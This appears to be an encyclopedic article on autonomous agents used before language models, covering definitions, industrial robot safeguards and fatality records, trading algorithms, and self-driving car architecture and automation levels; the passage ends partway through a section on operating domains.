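# Autonomous agents before language models: robots, self-driving cars, trading algorithms and virtual assistants, and their safety record

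## What counted as an autonomous agent before language models, and where were such agents used?

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one. Such systems were in commercial use for decades before developers began building agents on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate text. The main kinds in use before 2023 were industrial and mobile robots, self-driving cars, trading algorithms and virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Factory inspectors, road-safety agencies and financial regulators dealt with them separately, so the accident records are kept in different places and measure different things.

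### The definition of an agent

The standard textbook definition comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, they define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Actuators include motors and brakes, but also screens and network connections.

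They describe an agent's behaviour as a mathematical function, f : P* → A, which takes the whole history of percepts so far and returns one action. P is the set of possible percepts (what the sensors can report at one moment), P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A is the set of available actions. Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it occupies and whether there is dirt there, which makes four possible percepts, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One could in principle write the function as a table with a row for every history, but even for this machine, the table for histories of up to ten steps has 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ rows, or about 1.4 million. Nobody can check a practical agent by trying every history, so engineers either test a sample or restrict the setting so that fewer histories can arise.

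The vacuum cleaner also shows how a badly chosen goal goes wrong. If its designer scores it by the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean again. Russell and Norvig recommend scoring how clean the floor is instead.

Their definition is deliberately broad. A pocket calculator satisfies it, and they treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems rather than a way of sorting the world into agents and everything else. Researchers who built software agents in the 1990s wanted something narrower. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, proposed a "weak notion" with four properties:

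- autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people
- reactivity: it responds in good time to changes in its environment
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal

They also describe a stronger notion, common in AI research, in which designers also describe or build the agent in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. Their paper opens with imagined future scenes. In one, an email arrives accepting the user's conference paper, and a digital assistant, without prompting, searches several databases and displays the cheapest ways to travel, but leaves the user to buy the ticket.

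Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten existing definitions and added their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A thermostat and a bacterium both pass. A spell checker run on a finished document probably fails, but one that corrects words as the writer types might pass. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

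That feedback from action to later sensing is the part of the definition that matters most for safety, because it lets an agent compound its own errors. For example, a program told to sell shares when the price falls may push the price down by selling, detect the lower price and sell more.

### Who chooses, and who can stop it in time

To sort machines by how dangerous they are, it is better to ask who chooses the next action and who can stop it in time. A definition of "agent" that includes thermostats is too broad for this.

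In fixed automation, an engineer chooses every action in advance, and a worker beside the machine can usually cut the power. In automation under supervision, the machine chooses its actions, but a human supervisor watches it and is responsible for stepping in when it fails. An example is a car that steers itself while the driver watches the road. In full autonomy, the machine chooses its actions and nobody can prevent a wrong one from taking effect. Even a machine with an off switch can be fully autonomous if it acts faster than people can react. If a trading program sends one order every millisecond, a trader who needs one second to react will stop it about a thousand orders too late. Franklin and Graesser wrote in the 1990s that a human can pull the plug on a software agent, "but not always", since an agent that moves between computers on the internet may be beyond recall.

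Other writers measure autonomy differently. For Russell and Norvig, an agent is less autonomous the more it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check before pulling it in. Each time an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp repeats the whole routine, even after dozens of moves. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) ties autonomy to the range of goals a system can pursue, so a car that can handle junctions and overtaking is more autonomous than one that only keeps its lane. Both measures reflect capability but are poor guides to danger, since a fast trading program may learn nothing, pursue a single goal and still be impossible to interrupt.

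### From the first factory robot to driverless taxis

Commercial use began with the Unimate, a robot arm that barely qualifies as an autonomous agent. The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*, a museum record, places the first one at a General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey, where it unloaded a die-casting press. The Unimate stored its tasks on a magnetic drum and carried them out with a hydraulic arm, according to Guinness World Records' *First industrial production robot*. A machine that replays stored steps is fixed automation, but the Unimate belongs in this history because later, more capable robots inherited the safety methods developed for such arms.

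*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) includes a short history of later robots. Microprocessors, electric motors and touch sensors widened what robots could do in the 1970s, though most still worked inside cages or cells away from people. Early in the 21st century, guided vehicles and inspection machines appeared in businesses, and robotic vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers appeared in homes. The Roomba, the best-known household robot, went on sale in 2002. Next came collaborative robots, or "cobots", which work alongside people without a cage. Worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to about 400,000 in 2017.

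Computers took over some of the work of trading on Wall Street in the 1980s. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes "program trading" as the use of computers to trade set amounts of many stocks quickly when certain conditions held. One form was portfolio insurance, in which a model calculated the best ratio of stocks to cash at each level of the market. This meant selling as prices fell and buying as they rose. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 1986 that portfolio insurance covered pension funds with $30 billion in assets (*New ‘Program’ Trading Alters Face of Market*). Another form, index arbitrage, exploited gaps between the price of a stock index future and the prices of the stocks in the index. The New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system carried the resulting orders to the trading floor in bulk. These programs were slow by later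 standards. Portfolio insurers ran their models only periodically and then traded in batches, because constant recalculation took time and each trade cost money.

By the 2010s, computers were executing trades within microseconds or milliseconds. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates that such trading made up roughly 55 per cent of US share volume and about 40 per cent of European volume. These figures are approximate because high-frequency trading has no legal definition. They also leave out much other automated trading. SEC (2014), by staff of the US securities regulator, distinguishes high-frequency trading from the execution algorithms that split a pension fund's large order into many small ones and send them to the market over time. CFTC (2019), a study by the US futures regulator's staff of 30 contracts from 2013 to 2018, reports that the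 share of automatic orders increased. CFTC figures show that the automated share of trading rose even in slower markets, from 45.8 to 59.5 per cent for livestock futures and from 56.9 to 70.0 per cent for base metals between one two-year period and the next.

Self-driving cars came later and in far smaller numbers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005. No vehicle finished the first race, and five finished the second. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. At the end of 2022 driverless taxis still served only parts of a few cities. Sifakis calls earlier predictions that fully autonomous vehicles would arrive by 2020 completely wrong.

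Virtual assistants spread much faster because they needed no new machinery on the street. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon introduced the Echo, a speaker with the assistant Alexa, in 2014. By 2022, an assistant came as standard on iPhones and most Android phones. Many of their actions, such as setting a timer, began with a spoken request and ended within seconds. This makes assistants a borderline case under the definition, since the software determined how to interpret the task but the user chose it.

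Aircraft autopilots and driverless metro trains also act without a person approving each step, but trained pilots supervise autopilots, and the trains run on closed tracks that leave them few choices.

The table compares the four kinds as they stood around 2022.

| Kind of agent | What it could do | How fast it acted | Who could come to harm | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and mobile robots | Move, weld, lift, carry or clean within a set area | Fractions of a second to seconds per movement | Workers within reach; people sharing a floor with mobile robots | Damage to goods, yes; injury or death, no |
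| Self-driving cars | Steer, brake and choose a path on roads their makers had selected | Many decisions a second | Passengers, other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | Damage to vehicles, yes; injury or death, no |
| Trading algorithms | Place, change and cancel orders | Microseconds to seconds | The firm itself, its trading partners, other investors | In part: an exchange can cancel some plainly erroneous trades, but other losses stand |
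| Virtual assistants | Answer questions, play media, control home devices, send messages, place some orders | About a second or more per request | The user, the household, people within range of the microphone | A purchase, usually; the disclosure of a private conversation, no |

The fastest of these agents were trading algorithms, which posed no direct physical danger. The agents that could kill people acted slowly enough to leave a person at least some chance to react.

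### The vocabulary of assurance

Assurance means producing evidence, before and during a system's use, that the system is acceptably safe. Its basic terms predate all of these machines, and engineers use them fairly precisely.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a powered robot arm with a person within its reach. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A fence around the arm lowers the risk by making contact less likely, but it doesn't change the force of a blow. Slowing the arm down lowers the severity as well.

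Exposure is the amount of use, measured in miles, hours or tasks, and dividing failures by exposure gives a failure rate. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years of US records, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many hours people spent near robots. Exposure also limits what testing can prove. Sifakis gives a failure rate on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, as the level that safety-critical tasks require. A single machine running day and night would need about 11,400 years to accumulate that much use. A fleet of 10,000 would need a little over one year, but its makers would have exposed the public to the risk they were trying to measure during that time.

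A fail-safe state is a condition a system can enter after a fault without causing harm. For most robot arms this means standing still with the power off, and for a voice assistant it means doing nothing. A car on a motorway can't enter such a state immediately, because stopping in a traffic lane creates a new hazard. A trading program can cancel its open orders, but the firm still owns whatever the program has already bought.

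Redundancy means having a second component to do the job if the first fails. If two sensors each have a one in a thousand chance of failing during a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in a million. The calculation doesn't hold if the same cause can make both fail. For example, a low sun may blind two identical cameras at once, and two copies of a program have the same bugs.

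A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call the setting the operational design domain (here, "operating domain"). It covers the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which the system was designed. Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi, which would face snow most of the time in Alaska and hardly ever in Southern California. A safety case for the taxi in Southern California would not show that it is safe in Alaska. A narrow domain also makes the argument easier to build. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, whose designer can assume constant lighting, familiar parts and only two actions, accept or reject.

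### Why 2023 is the dividing line

Until 2023, each agent in wide commercial use did one job or a few. The maker of a welding robot or a trading program could list its possible actions before it shipped. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins that let its chatbot ChatGPT call outside services, and an independent developer released Auto-GPT, which broke a user's goal into steps and fed a language model's output back into the model until the output marked the goal as complete. Researchers had built similar prototypes earlier, but from that spring anyone with some technical skill could run one. General-purpose agents of this type use software tools to do many kinds of task, and they have no short list of possible actions and no obvious operating domain.

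It also changes faster. According to *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026), developers revise models, prompts and tool interfaces over days or weeks, while companies certify robots, vehicles and medical devices and then operate them for years or even decades. Evidence about one version may therefore be out of date before anyone finishes collecting it.

Before 2023, self-driving cars already relied on neural networks to recognise pedestrians. The companies that ran them could decide which streets the cars would drive on, but could not prove how the networks would respond to every scene. Sifakis argues that traditional systems earned trust through provable properties and known limits, while AI systems are opaque and learn their behaviour from data, but this contrast is too simple for that period.

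## How were robots kept from hurting people, and how well did it work?

Early factory robots could not detect people, so factories used fences to keep workers away from moving robots during normal production. Workers who went inside the fence to repair a robot had to lock its power off first. If the robot had to move while a worker taught it a task, it ran slowly under that worker's control. Known deaths are few, about 1.6 a year in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and more than half of them happened during maintenance.

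### Fence, lock and slow speed

*Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987) describes the method US factories knew in the 1980s for protecting workers from robots. It was published by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. The guidelines start from the robot's work envelope, which is all the space the arm and its tool can reach under any possible program. A job may use only a small part of that space, but a new program or a fault could send the arm elsewhere, so the fence goes around the whole envelope.

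Each gate in the fence has an interlock that stops the robot and the machinery connected to it when the gate opens. To restart them, someone must close the gate and press a switch outside the fence. Otherwise, a gate that swung shut behind a worker could start the robot with the worker inside. The guidelines also allow light curtains (rows of beams that detect anyone crossing them) and pressure-sensitive floor mats, as long as a fault in the device cannot cause an accident. They allow a low railing or a hanging chain only where the hazard is minimal and a proper fence is not feasible, since a person can climb over a railing or duck under a chain.

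A robot arm that suddenly loses power may drop or fling the part it is holding, so OSHA recommended brakes that act against the arm's momentum. It also recommended emergency stop buttons within easy reach, and controls that prevented a robot from restarting by itself when power returned after a failure.

Lockout protects the people who repair robots. Each robot has its own circuit breaker, which a worker can lock only in the "off" position. The worker also releases any energy left in springs and pressurised tanks, which can move an arm even after the electricity is off. Switching off the power without locking it is not enough. In one accident described in the guidelines, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm hit the worker's hand.

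Lockout can't be used while teaching a robot, because the arm has to move. The programmer usually drives the arm through the task one step at a time with a hand-held control called a teach pendant, and stores the steps for the robot to repeat. This often requires standing inside the fence. The guidelines limit the arm to 250 millimetres a second whenever someone is inside. If the programmer needs one second to react to a wrong movement, the arm will travel 25 centimetres at that limit, compared with two metres if it were moving at two metres a second.

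The pendant usually includes an enabling device, a switch with three positions. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the agency's current technical manual, explains that the robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm, which matters because a frightened person may do either.

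Even with these safeguards, workers can get hurt because they get used to the robot. A robot may make some movements only rarely, so a worker who has watched it for an hour may not have seen everything it does. According to OSHA's manual, the most common problem is that workers become overfamiliar with the robot and put themselves in a hazardous position while programming or repairing it.

### What the standards require

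ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, so it applies mainly to the manufacturer. Part 2 covers the complete installation and applies mainly to the integrator, the company that combines the robot with tools, conveyors and fences. The United States has had its own standard, R15.06, since 1986, and the 2012 edition of R15.06 follows ISO 10218. ISO issued new editions of both parts in 2025.

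According to OSHA, the 2012 standard calls for a written risk assessment of every installation before it enters service. The assessors list the tasks people will perform around the robot, the hazards of each task and the measures that will reduce them. The preferred measure is to design the hazard out, followed by guards and sensors. Written procedures, training and protective clothing come last because they work only if people comply every time.

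Two identical robots in the same plant need separate assessments, because one may stand close enough to a wall to crush a person against it, while the other leaves people room to step back. Approval therefore covers a particular arm doing a particular job in a particular place. The employer then has to keep the installation as it was when the integrator tested it. OSHA suggests repeating the tests of how quickly the robot stops and comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings. The code will differ if someone has changed a setting since the last inspection.

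These arrangements depend on conditions that are common in factories. The engineer knows the arm's maximum reach, the job seldom changes, and stopping the robot partway through usually loses only some production.

### The deaths of 1979 and 1984

The first known robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979. Layne recounts that an arm used for retrieving parts struck a worker and killed him. The robot kept running, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes.

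Investigators studied the next known case far more closely. On 21 July 1984, at a die-casting company in Michigan, a robot was taking metal castings out of a machine, dipping them in a cooling tank and placing them in a press. It repeated this 27-step cycle about once a minute. Its operator, aged 34, had 15 years' experience of die casting and had completed a week's training on the robot less than a month before. At about one o'clock he entered the work envelope while the robot was running. Nobody knows why, but he was carrying an air hose and may have wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor.

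*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that the rear of the robot then swung round and pinned him against a steel "safety pole". The company had installed the pole to limit the arm's movement if it went out of control. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because its program still called for it to complete the movement. An operator at the next machine heard the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Co-workers could not move the robot with its teach pendant, and the director of manufacturing finally freed him with a pendant from another robot. The man died five days later.

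Sanderson and colleagues, who investigated for the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), concluded that the major factor may have been the man's own behaviour. His trainers and co-workers had warned him not to enter while the robot was running. The investigators' description of the workplace gives at least as much reason to blame its layout. The barrier consisted of two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate, but there was an 81-centimetre opening beside the gate and a 48-centimetre gap at the other end of the rail. A person could walk through the opening beside the gate without triggering the interlock. The pole was the only thing at that spot he could have been crushed against. The company later replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps.

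CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) described the case as the first documented robot-related death in the United States that NIOSH knew of at the time. NIOSH, the institute responsible for studying such deaths, had therefore missed the 1979 death for more than five years.

Four earlier deaths in Japan followed a similar pattern, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Experienced workers had gone in to fix a problem, and the robot had crushed them against other equipment. One repairman climbed over a fence and was pushed into a grinding machine by a robot. Another man climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third restarted a robot before he was completely clear of it. The fourth died when a colleague started a welding robot without realising that he was still inside its working area.

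Unauthorised entry accounted for only 11.2 per cent of robot injuries in an early Japanese survey and 5.1 per cent in a Swedish one, according to the CDC. In both countries, the largest share of injuries happened while someone was programming or repairing the robot, which often requires being near it.

### Counting the deaths

The most careful count of robot-related deaths in the US comes from Layne, also of NIOSH. He used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton". He then read every match to check that a robot had played a part, and excluded cases that mentioned robots only as part of the victim's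 usual job.

His count of 41 deaths breaks down as follows:

| Feature of the death | Number out of 41 |
|---|---|
| The robot was stationary | 34 |
| The robot was mobile | 7 |
| The robot hit or caught the victim while moving under its own power | 32 |
| The description mentions maintenance of the robot | 24 |
| The description mentions a robotic cell, cage or curtain | 10 |

These categories overlap. The kind of work is known for 17 of the 24 maintenance cases, and in 12 of those the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Such jobs are short and often urgent, so workers are under pressure to skip lockout. The work itself can also start the robot. In one non-fatal accident that OSHA describes, a contractor cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could continue,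 and the arm struck him.

Layne counted seven deaths in 1992–1997, then nine, nine, seven and nine in the five-year periods up to 2017. Worldwide robot installations rose eightfold over roughly the same years, so deaths per robot probably fell. But without figures for workers' exposure to robots, this doesn't show that the work became safer. If newer robots jammed less often, for example, deaths per robot could fall while each visit inside the fence remained just as dangerous.

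The counts are also too small to be very informative. If the true average were eight deaths per period, about 80% of periods would have between five and eleven deaths by chance alone, so a 25% fall in the real danger could easily go unnoticed.

The census descriptions also became more detailed over time. They included the type of robot for only 10 of the 19 deaths in the first half of Layne's study, compared with 20 of the 22 in the second half. Layne believes he undercounted, and his search probably missed more early deaths than later ones, so the true number may have fallen while his count stayed flat. Better descriptions may also explain why cases mentioning maintenance rose from 8 in the first half to 16 in the second.

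NIOSH (2017) had earlier reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, when it announced a new research centre for workplace robots. That is 20 more than Layne found in a period two years longer. Both figures came from the same census, according to a trade-press report, ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). The announcement gave no method, and Layne's paper does not reconcile the numbers. A looser definition of "robot", or a keyword search without Layne's check of each match, could explain the difference. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview on the institute's website, now gives the figure of 41.

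Keyword searches can overstate how many people robots have hurt. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include a robot arm crushing a worker's chest in February 2024, but also a worker's death from natural causes in April 2023.

Even the higher figure is small compared with workplace deaths from machinery in general. LexisNexis (2015), summarising a study of the same census for 1992–2010, put deaths caused by machines at about 770 a year. Robots account for about 0.2 per cent of that number by Layne's count. This does not show that a robot is safer than a tractor or a press, because there were far fewer robots and most of them stood behind fences.

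### Injuries that did not kill

Because injuries are more common than deaths, they show more clearly what the safeguards missed. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the reports that US employers must send to OSHA after severe injuries, such as amputations. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

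The amputated fingers point to a gap in the protection. A light curtain or floor mat may detect a person walking into a cell but miss a hand reaching past the sensor's edge. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of injuries. The researchers searched insurance claims for robot-related words, and reviewers then read 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076. In about 85 per cent of these, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Six claims for permanent total disability made up 49 per cent of the total cost of $8.3 million.

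Many of these injuries had little to do with a robot hitting someone. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts for the robot, accounted for 21 per cent of claims, and falls, slips and trips for another 11 per cent. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases. Interlocks don't prevent injuries from tripping over a cable or lifting heavy parts all day at the pace the machine sets.

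Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, and claims involving at least eight days off work fell by 61 per cent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible, since claims fell while robot use grew, but the evidence is weak. They had no reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate claim rates, and the data leave out most very large employers, which insure themselves. Claims would also fall if factory jobs disappeared or big employers left the state scheme, even if robots were no safer. The last year of the study was also the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

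Sweden had one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, according to Sanderson and colleagues. That rate is per robot rather than per hour, and it describes equipment from almost half a century ago.

### Arms that work beside people

A fence takes up floor space and keeps a person and a robot from working on the same part. Collaborative robots work without one, so something else has to prevent injury when a person comes close. OSHA describes several methods, which engineers often combine.

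Under hand guiding, the robot moves only while a worker steers it and holds down a control. It can lift a heavy box while the worker decides where the box goes. Hand guiding applies the principle of the enabling device, already used when teaching robots, to everyday production.

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but keeps the contact too gentle to injure them. Some robot arms are too light and slow to do harm, while others have sensors in their joints that detect a collision and stop the motors. The permitted force depends on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away, so engineers assess a blow that pushes a person's arm aside separately from contact that traps a hand against a table. They measure the forces before the system enters service, and they must arrange the work so that the robot does not touch the face, temples or throat.

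These limits apply to the complete installation, because a force-limited arm holding a sharp blade is still dangerous. OSHA warns that even robots that can carry only three kilograms may perform very dangerous jobs. Force limiting also reduces productivity, because such robots usually run far below their maximum speed and load.

Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact altogether. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down as the person approaches and stops before they can touch it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots published in 2016, gives a formula for the minimum distance. With its two allowances for measurement error combined into one, it reads:

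S = H + R + B + C + Z

S is the distance at which the robot must begin to stop. H is how far the person walks before the robot stops. R is how far the robot travels before its brakes act, and B is how far it travels while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach towards the robot before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

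Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The sensors and controller need 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. In the second column of figures, the arm moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard, so it stops in 0.15 seconds. The values for C and Z are illustrative.

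| Term | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| H, the person's approach | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| R, robot travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| B, braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| C, reach before detection | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z, position errors | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| S, minimum distance | 1.21 m | 0.81 m |

Halving the arm's speed lets the person come 40 centimetres closer. At both speeds, about half of the distance allows for the person continuing to walk. At the higher speed, another tenth of a second of reaction time would add 26 centimetres. The distance also depends on the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres a second would cover 1.2 metres before the faster arm stopped, and could reach it while it was still moving.

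It is hard to say how well these methods work in practice. Suresh and colleagues classified 76 per cent of the Ohio claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but they included any job of a collaborative kind, such as assembly, welding and handling materials. At least 150 of all the claims involved a robot in a cage, and most records did not mention whether there was a cage. The 76 per cent figure therefore does not show what share of injuries were caused by robots designed to work without a fence.

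### Vehicles that move among people

A mobile robot's hazards move with it, so a fence can protect people only if it keeps them out of the whole area where the robot operates. Warehouse vehicles instead detect obstacles and stop or steer around them. Stopping safely is usually easy, since a slow vehicle standing in an aisle does little harm, but restarting is more dangerous.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a 2015 death at a water-bottling company in Washington state involving a driverless forklift that navigated the warehouse with lasers and reflectors. When its sensors detected an object in its path, the forklift sounded an alarm and stopped. The manufacturer instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing the object. Otherwise, the forklift would restart by itself as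 soon as the path was clear.

A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard the alarm. Investigators believe that a piece of plastic had stuck to the forklift's raised forks and that he bent or knelt beneath them to pull it off without pressing the emergency stop. He was outside the area that the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed operating, and the forks came down and crushed him.

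OSHA's 1987 guidelines had already dealt with this kind of danger for fenced robots by requiring someone outside the fence to restart the machine deliberately. The forklift had no such step, so removing the obstruction restarted it. Automatic restarts save time when a person merely walks past, but the sensors could not tell an empty path from one where a worker was kneeling out of view.

The state investigators recommended that employers include the manufacturer's instructions in their procedures, train workers in them and carry out spot checks. Employers can do these things without redesigning the vehicle, but they all rely on people remembering what to do, which is the least preferred kind of protection. A manufacturer could go further by requiring a worker to press a button before the forklift moves again, or by adding sensors that cover the space under the forks.

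Emergency controls can also be badly placed. In one of the Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues reviewed, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

A US standard specifically for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, did not appear until 2020, and a second part covering complete installations followed in 2023. By then, companies had been running these robots among their workers for years.

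## How did self-driving cars work, and how did they reach public roads?

A self-driving car can't be fenced off from the people around it, so its software has to detect them, predict their movements and avoid them many times a second. Companies brought these systems to public roads in two ways. Tesla and other carmakers sold driver assistance that worked on many roads but needed the owner to watch it constantly. Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, removed the driver, but only in small areas that they had mapped in advance and later enlarged. Carmakers could sell driver assistance without prior regulatory approval, whereas California required a separate permit for each step towards a driverless taxi.

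### From sensors to steering

Most self-driving cars before 2023 split the work between several programs, each passing its results to the next. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of such systems, divides the work into perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras show the colour of a traffic light but measure distance poorly. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, even in fog. Sensor errors are mostly missing information, such as when a parked van hides a child or low sun washes out a camera image. Heavy rain can also reflect laser pulses and produce lidar points where there is no obstacle.

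Perception software groups sensor data into objects and classifies each one, for example as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. It can miss an object, report one that does not exist, or get its position or class wrong. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) cites a fatal Tesla crash in which the software misclassified a white trailer as sky, so the later stages of the system received no obstacle to avoid.

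Localisation means working out where the car is, often by matching laser scans against a stored map. According to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023), these maps are much more detailed than those human drivers use. If the car's estimated position is off by half a metre, every lane line shifts by the same amount, and a cyclist at the edge of the lane may appear to be on the pavement.

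The software needs an object's past positions to predict where it will go. If the car can measure a pedestrian's position to within 10 centimetres, two measurements a tenth of a second apart could give a speed that is wrong by 2 metres a second, which is faster than most people walk. Measuring over a full second cuts the possible error to 0.2 metres a second, but makes the software slower to detect when the pedestrian starts to run. Even the smaller error puts the predicted position off by 60 centimetres after three seconds. Misclassifying an object also leads to a wrong prediction, because cyclists and pedestrians move differently.

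The planner chooses a path and a speed that obey the traffic rules and avoid the predicted paths of other road users. It can make mistakes, such as pulling into too small a gap or stopping unnecessarily, and it also assumes that its input is correct. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for tracing failures to a stage, therefore tests the planned path against the objects that the earlier stages reported. A planner can pass this test even when the car hits someone the perception software missed.

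*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) separates perception errors that change how the planner ranks its options from those that do not. A 20-centimetre error in the estimated width of a car parked on the other side of the road probably changes nothing, but the same error for a cyclist the self-driving car is overtaking could cause a collision. A perception system's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safely the car will drive.

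Finally, the control software turns the planned path into steering, braking and acceleration. Its typical error is a gap between the planned and actual movement, for example when a wet road lengthens the braking distance. *VAP* (2024) describes control as the stage that needs the least computing but is the most vulnerable to errors. It is probably so vulnerable because no later stage can filter out a bad command before it reaches the wheels and brakes.

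The whole sequence has to run quickly. The car in *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) issued commands ten times a second, so at 65 miles an hour it would travel 2.9 metres between commands.

Dividing the work this way lets engineers test each stage separately and add simple emergency rules on top of a complicated planner. An end-to-end system instead uses one neural network to convert sensor data directly into driving commands. This removes the hand-designed connections between stages but makes it harder to find out why the car did something wrong.

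### Who has to watch the road

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. The definitions below come from the 2021 edition of its voluntary standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, first issued in 2014.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
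| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operating domain | Need not supervise, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operating domain and handles its own failures | Nothing while the system is driving |
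| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a typical driver could | Nothing while the system is driving |

The difference between levels 2 and 4 matters most for safety. A level 2 system can miss a hazard and still be working as designed, because the driver is expected to notice it. At level 4, nobody needs to supervise as long as the car stays within its operating domain. SAE gives the example of a faulty brake that pulls a car to the left in slow traffic. At level 2, the driver has to notice the pull and correct the steering, while a level 4 system detects the fault, corrects the steering and brings the car to what SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road.

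A lower-level system can be harder to build than a higher-level one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, but SAE considers a level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather much harder to build. The levels also describe the role the designer gives the driver, so a level 2 car is still level 2 if the driver falls asleep instead of supervising it.

A level 4 car may also get help from people elsewhere. In another of SAE's examples, a car stops in front of an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does the driving while the assistant advises it.

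### Setting the operating domain

Cruise's first permit for paid driverless rides shows how a company and its regulators can define an operating domain. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, Cruise could use 30 cars on selected streets in San Francisco. The cars could drive at up to 30 miles an hour between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but not in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow.

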